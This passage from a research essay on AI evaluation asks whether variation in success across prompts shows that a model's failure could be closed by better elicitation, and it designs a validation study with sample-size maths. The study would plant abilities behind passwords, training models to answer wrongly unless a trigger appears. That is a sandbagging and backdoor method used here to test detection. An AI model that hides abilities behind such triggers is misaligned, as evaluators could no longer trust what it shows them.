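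All these models had unusual training, so their sensitivity may not carry over to the everyday habits of commercial assistants. But they show why a flat result can mislead here too. Twenty harmless answers to twenty standard questions are weak evidence of how a model will answer a prompt that resembles the harmful data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also found that a low overall rate can conceal large changes in particular behaviours.

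### When the model keeps its own definition

Some habits persist even after a direct instruction. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied models that label online comments as toxic or not. Each dataset's labels follow one definition of "toxic", such as an attack on a protected group or any disruptive behaviour in a game. To label the comments, nine models were first given only the category's name, and then the dataset's definition, worked examples or prompts from an optimiser.

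The additions corrected only 34.8% of the original errors, and only 20.8% of those where the model had reported more than 90% confidence in the wrong label. A three-turn conversation that added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider had corrected 18.7% of errors by the end. The additions also made some correct labels wrong. About 20% of the original labels were wrong, so correcting a third of them would by itself raise accuracy by about seven points, but adding the definition raised it by less than two, from 80.3% to 82.0%.

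Casanova and colleagues attribute this to concepts the models formed in training. They asked each model to explain the category in its own words and measured how closely the explanation matched the dataset's definition. Across 54 pairs of models and datasets, closer matches correlated with higher accuracy, at 0.41 after adjusting for how difficult each dataset was.

The definitions did affect the models' labels. When Casanova and colleagues supplied definitions from other datasets, narrow ones made the models label too few comments as toxic, by up to 12 percentage points, and broad ones made them label too many, by up to 13. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition. A tester who looked only at that range would infer that the errors came from a default that a better prompt could change, but most individual errors remained when the definition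 changed. The definitions evidently changed how readily a model labeled comments toxic more than they changed which comments it treated as most toxic.

Some of the persistent errors may come from the labels or the prompts rather than the models. If the human labels don't follow the stated definition, a model that applied it perfectly would still be scored as wrong on some comments. Other errors were on one-word comments from games, such as "noob", whose meaning depends on a conversation that the prompt left out. Casanova and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate a lack of ability from the effects of safety training. They did not try further training on the task, so we know only that the errors persist across the prompts they used.

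### Two questions to keep apart

A tester who studies a habit has to ask whether any prompt can produce the wanted behaviour, and whether the behaviour holds in ordinary use. Let r(x) be how often the model shows the behaviour in response to request x, and w(x) the share of ordinary requests that are like x. The first question is about the largest r(x), and the variance test can help to answer it. The second is about the average over real requests,

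w(x₁)·r(x₁) + w(x₂)·r(x₂) + …

Suppose a model corrects 95% of mistaken users who ask for blunt criticism and 20% of those who don't, and one user in a hundred asks. The rates differ by 75 points, but the model corrects only about 21% of mistaken users overall. If the developer puts the request for bluntness in the system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, the overall rate could rise to 95%. The developer would need to measure whether it does, because the instruction may have less effect in long conversations or when a user asks for encouragement.

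To answer the second question, the tester runs a sample of real requests exactly as users would send them. For flattery, the sample has to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, because telling the model to be blunt may also make it reject correct claims. For a harmful habit, a low average is not enough if some requests reliably trigger it, so the tester also has to search for the worst r(x).

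## What experiment would show whether the test can be trusted?

The experiment would run the variance test on failures whose true status the researchers already know, or will learn later, and count how often the test is right. No published study appears to have done this. The closest one is about why programs that rewrite prompts improve results on some tasks and not on others.

### The closest existing study

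In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write 16 system prompts. The model then answered each question 128 times with each prompt, and the researchers subtracted the sampling variance from the observed variance between prompts. Success depended heavily on the prompt for 64 questions about following exact instructions, but much less for the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The researchers also trained the prompt-writing model by rewarding prompts that led to correct answers. This raised scores on instruction following but not on the AIME.

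Next they trained the prompt writer on ten AIME questions, one at a time. Training raised the success rate more on questions where it had varied more between prompts, and the relationship was roughly linear.

That result favours the variance test, but partly because the study measured improvement as the average success of all the prompts the model wrote. If the success rates of its early prompts range from 20% to 80%, the model can raise the average just by writing more prompts like the good ones, but if they all succeed 40% of the time, it has no better prompt to imitate. The spread therefore measures the room for this one kind of improvement, and does not necessarily predict whether an unfamiliar kind of prompt, a tool or further training would help.

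The gains also came on the same question used for training, and they did not carry over well. After training on one high-variance question, the prompts scored 45.0% on the following year's competition, down from 47.0% before training. Training on a pair of high-variance questions raised the score to 54.0%. Variance was evidently useful for choosing which questions to train on, but nobody knew in advance which of the ten questions the model could solve. If a question had failed with all 16 prompts, its variance would have been zero whether the ability was hidden or missing.

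### Collecting failures with known answers

In this experiment, a failure is one model paired with one kind of task that it rarely gets right with the original prompt. To create closable failures, the researchers plant abilities in models and hide them in several ways, because some ways resist prompts much better than others. A password that unlocks a hidden ability is itself a prompt that works, so it belongs to the means that define "closable", but the researchers have to leave it out of the push set. They also have to check that the score with the password reaches the required success rate t, because otherwise they have no evidence that the failure is closable.

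Creating fixed failures requires models that never received the necessary knowledge, and the cleanest approach is to pair each one with a model that did. For example, researchers could invent 500 facts about a fictional country called Arvenia. They would train copy A of a model on these facts, then train it to give wrong answers about Arvenia unless the prompt contains a password. Copy B would get the same amount of training on a different fictional country, then the same training in wrong answers about Arvenia. Without the password, both copies would fail in the same way. A prompt that contains none of the facts could still get copy A to answer correctly, but copy B could only guess. If the test classifies both copies the same way, it has not detected copy A's ability to answer.

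A collection made up only of missing facts would make the test look more accurate than it is, because the success rate stays near zero with every prompt and the test easily classifies these failures as fixed. False positives are more likely when a prompt raises the score without reaching the required rate, for example from 5% to 25% when t is 50%. The collection should therefore include questions that a model can guess and long tasks in which small errors build up, such as large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. It is less certain that these failures are fixed, so the researchers should report them separately.

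The experiment also needs natural failures, since planted ones may behave differently. Natural failures can only be labelled after people have tried to close them, so the researchers first run the test on each one, record the verdict and hide it. Other people then spend a year trying more prompts, better scaffolds and fine-tuning, with the same budget for each failure. If they knew the verdicts, they would probably work harder on the failures marked "closable" and so make those verdicts come true.

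Any failure classified as "fixed" might still be closed later, so the study should report how many failures had been closed by each date. For instance, after six months people might have closed 40% of the failures classified as closable and 10% of those classified as fixed.

The model has to stay the same throughout, so open models are the safest choice because researchers can store their weights. Storing the weights isn't quite enough, though. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

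The researchers should also record which method closed each failure, because fine-tuning may have taught the model the ability rather than revealing one it already had. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure for this, excess description length, which would be easy to record because it needs only the training log and a test set. However, they support it only with proofs and toy models, so a validation study should not rely on it alone.

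Models that companies have already trained further could supply more natural cases. *NeuReasoner* (2026) compares base models under a structured prompting method with versions trained to reason. In several domains, prompting worked as well as training or better, but risk-taking and control under uncertainty were harder to recover by prompting. A failure that training removed but prompting did not would make a useful test case, although its label would still be uncertain.

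### Running the test

For each failure, the researchers would take these steps:

1. Before anyone runs a prompt, write down the push set, the scoring rule, the required success rate t and the cut-offs to try for a "large" variance.
2. Add neutral control prompts that match the pushes in length and position.
3. Divide the items at random into two halves.
4. Run every prompt on every item at least twice, without telling the people who run and score the prompts which failures are closable.
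5. Use the first half to calculate the between-prompt variance and choose the best prompt.
6. Score the chosen prompt on the second half.

Preregistration, or writing the plan down first, stops researchers from adding a prompt or moving a cut-off once they see which failures the test got wrong. The people who write the pushes should not have worked on the planting, since they might write prompts that happen to suit the lock.

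Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, show how much the controls matter. They gave models logical formulas and asked whether any choice of true and false for the variables would make the formula true. Llama 3 70B often said yes when the answer was no. A prompt asking for another careful attempt corrected 6 of 52 such errors, while one telling the model to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions corrected 44.

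The plain retry shows that most of the errors weren't bad luck. It is a weaker control for the advice about contradictions because, as Sourav and Balwani acknowledge, the two prompts differed in length and detail. The comparison also covered only formulas that nothing can satisfy, so a prompt that made the model answer "unsatisfiable" more often would have looked successful even if the reasoning had not improved. A validation study should include items for which the opposite answer is correct.

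### How many runs and how many failures

Suppose a control prompt succeeds 10% of the time and a push 30% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each prompt needs n runs, where

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With 10% and 30%, n is 62.

If the study tries 12 pushes, the simplest safeguard against chance effects is to divide the 5% level by 12, which raises n to 109. Repeated runs of one item also tend to agree, so they carry less information than runs of different items. With k runs per item and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

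1 + (k − 1)ρ.

With two runs per item and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.3, which raises the number of runs needed from 109 to 142. Each half of the item set could then have 80 items with two runs each, or 160 runs per prompt. This is slightly more than necessary, especially as all the prompts get the same items.

The number of failures determines how well the study can measure the test's accuracy. If the test detects about 80% of closable failures, then estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes

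1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

closable failures. That this number equals the number of runs above is a coincidence. Estimating the rate to within five points would take 246 failures. The study must also estimate the false-alarm rate, which is the share of fixed failures that the test calls closable. If it is about 5%, estimating it to within five points takes about 73 fixed failures.

These numbers hold only if the failures are independent. Suppose the researchers hide ten abilities in each of six models, and the test's results for abilities in the same model have a correlation of 0.5. The correction for repeated observations is then a factor of 5.5, so the 60 failures give only about as much information as 11 independent ones. Using many models, with one or two hidden abilities in each, is better.

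With 12 pushes, the original prompt and three neutral controls, testing one failure takes 16 × 160 × 2 = 5,120 runs, so testing all 135 failures with known answers would take 691,200. At 1,500 tokens per run, that is about a billion tokens, as many as in the AES case. Small open models would cost much less to run than Claude did there, but planting the abilities would add the cost of training.

### Choosing a cut-off

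No single value of the between-prompt standard deviation separates a large swing from a flat result. A lower cut-off detects more closable failures but raises more false alarms, so the study should report both rates at several cut-offs. The table uses invented counts to show what the results might look like. Its last two columns assume that half of all failures are closable.

| Cut-off for the standard deviation | Closable failures detected | Fixed failures called closable | Chance of "closable" after a large swing | Chance of "closable" after a flat result |
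|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 of 62 (81%) | 15 of 73 (21%) | 80% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 40 of 62 (65%) | 6 of 73 (8%) | 89% | 28% |
| 0.20 | 22 of 62 (35%) | 1 of 73 (1%) | 96% | 40% |

The best cut-off depends on which mistake is worse. A company that would otherwise retrain its model might accept some false alarms, because trying a few more prompts takes little effort. Someone who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability should worry more about the closable failures the test misses, and even the lowest cut-off in this example misses 12 of the 62.

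### Does variance beat simpler signals?

The variance test is only worth using if it predicts closure better than other signals that take about the same effort. A convenient measure is the chance that a signal gives a randomly chosen closable failure a higher score than a randomly chosen fixed one. This chance is 50% for a useless signal and 100% for a perfect one. With 62 closable and 73 fixed failures, an estimate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points. The study could therefore distinguish a good signal from a poor one, but it might not rank two good ones reliably.

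The most obvious alternative predictor is the best held-out score. Comparing it with the spread across prompts is most informative for failures that the push set has not closed. Among those, the researchers can check whether a failure whose best prompt scores 20% is more likely to close later than one whose best prompt scores near zero, and whether knowing the spread improves the prediction.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests a similar signal. It treats success on at least one paraphrase of a question as a sign of latent knowledge, and success on every paraphrase as a sign of reliable capability. But a model that guesses independently among four options has a 94% chance of getting at least one of ten paraphrases right. To use this signal, the researchers would have to subtract the success rate expected from guessing alone.

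Alongside the spread, the practitioner's guide recommends checking whether the model succeeds on easier versions of the task and whether similar models succeed. The paired models can't test either check fairly, because easier questions about Arvenia may be locked too and no other model has read about Arvenia. Natural failures are a better test of both checks, although a similar model may succeed simply because its training data differed.

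Early signs in the model's reasoning could be the signal that takes the least compute to obtain. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested four open reasoning models on competition mathematics and counted phrases that express confidence, such as "I think it's correct", and doubt, such as "I'm not 100% sure". When doubt was more frequent, the final answer was always wrong. When confidence was more frequent, the answer was right in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the model.

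To turn this into an early warning, they divided the reasoning into stages, such as 50 equal parts, and flagged a question once doubt had outweighed confidence in more than a set share of the stages so far. For GPT-OSS 20B, this method was already accurate after 2% of the reasoning. A simple classifier did even better, separating the questions the model would solve from the rest with 97% to 99% accuracy. It used the model's internal state at the end of the question, before any reasoning.

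However, Zhang, Fu and colleagues define the boundary of a model's capability by what it solves in one fixed setup. Their signals predict failure in that setup, so they may not separate closable failures from the rest. The early AES runs contained plenty of doubt, yet that failure closed. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also caution that the signals may partly reflect how difficult a question is. To test the signals as rivals to variance, researchers would apply them only to questions the model fails and check whether the failures with less doubt close more often.

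Such signals may also work for some models and not others. Sourav and Balwani looked for repetitive checking and early conclusions in models' reasoning about formulas. Their method flagged 80% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers before the model gave them, but only 36% of Llama 3 70B's. They say users of the method should also measure how often it flags correct answers, and whether a simpler signal, such as the length of the reasoning, works just as well.

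A combination of signals might predict closure better than any single one. The researchers would have to fit the combination on some failures and test it on others, keeping all failures from the same model on the same side of that split so that the fit could not rely on what they share. Broadwater and Broadwater used a similar procedure to predict which prompts would later produce an unsafe answer after producing none in five runs. They fitted their ranking to the five-run results, kept related prompts in the same group, and used the 150 later runs only to check the ranking.

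For Qwen 2.5 7B, the top tenth of the ranking contained 2.5 times as many of these prompts as a random tenth would have. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed gave a factor of 2.4, while ranking them by length did worse than chance. A validation study should therefore include simple signals, because a complicated one may add very little.

### What existing protocols cover

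In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a summary of its own elicitation procedure. It includes a checklist for the Institute's researchers, who must choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into the search, and report negative results as well as positive ones. They also check that egregious failures have been fixed, that tools are used properly, and that they have exhausted "prompt techniques that could improve model performance". The Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

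Most of this would be useful in a validation study. But the summary doesn't include a plan for trying the procedure on failures already known to be closable or not, an estimate of how often elicitation misses an ability, a rule for deciding when prompt techniques are exhausted, or an explanation of what a large or small spread between prompts implies.

The Institute wants to find the most that a model can do, so its researchers should keep changing their prompts in response to what they see. Validating the variance test, however, requires a fixed push set, and a study with one would not show how often a skilled team misses an ability. To measure that, the researchers could give several teams the paired models and a fixed number of days, without telling them which copies have the hidden knowledge.

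The International Network refers evaluators to the Institute's protocol for detail. It suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for improving the prompts and other settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It also recommends repeating runs, calculating how many items are needed, and recording every setting that the evaluators tried and discarded.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a validation study has a good reason to use equal halves instead. If only a fifth of the 160 items were kept for the final score, each prompt would get 64 runs on them, and the margin of error for a success rate near 50% would be about 12 points. With equal halves, each prompt would get 160 runs, and the margin would be about 8 points. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator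 who follows it and gets a flat result still has to decide what that result means.

### A short form for reporting a verdict

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. A verdict of "fixed" depends on the same assumption. Four entries are enough for a reader to judge it, as in this invented example, which uses the 0.10 cut-off from the table above.

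| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Means tried | 12 prompts of six kinds, with the full text attached; no tools and no further training |
| Budget | 5,120 runs, about 8 million tokens |
| Best held-out score | 9% (95% confidence interval 5% to 15%); required rate 50% |
| Estimated miss rate | 35% for planted abilities (22 of 62); unknown for natural failures |

These entries support the verdict "not closed by these prompts within this budget". Until someone runs a validation study, anyone using the variance test has to record its miss rate as "unknown".
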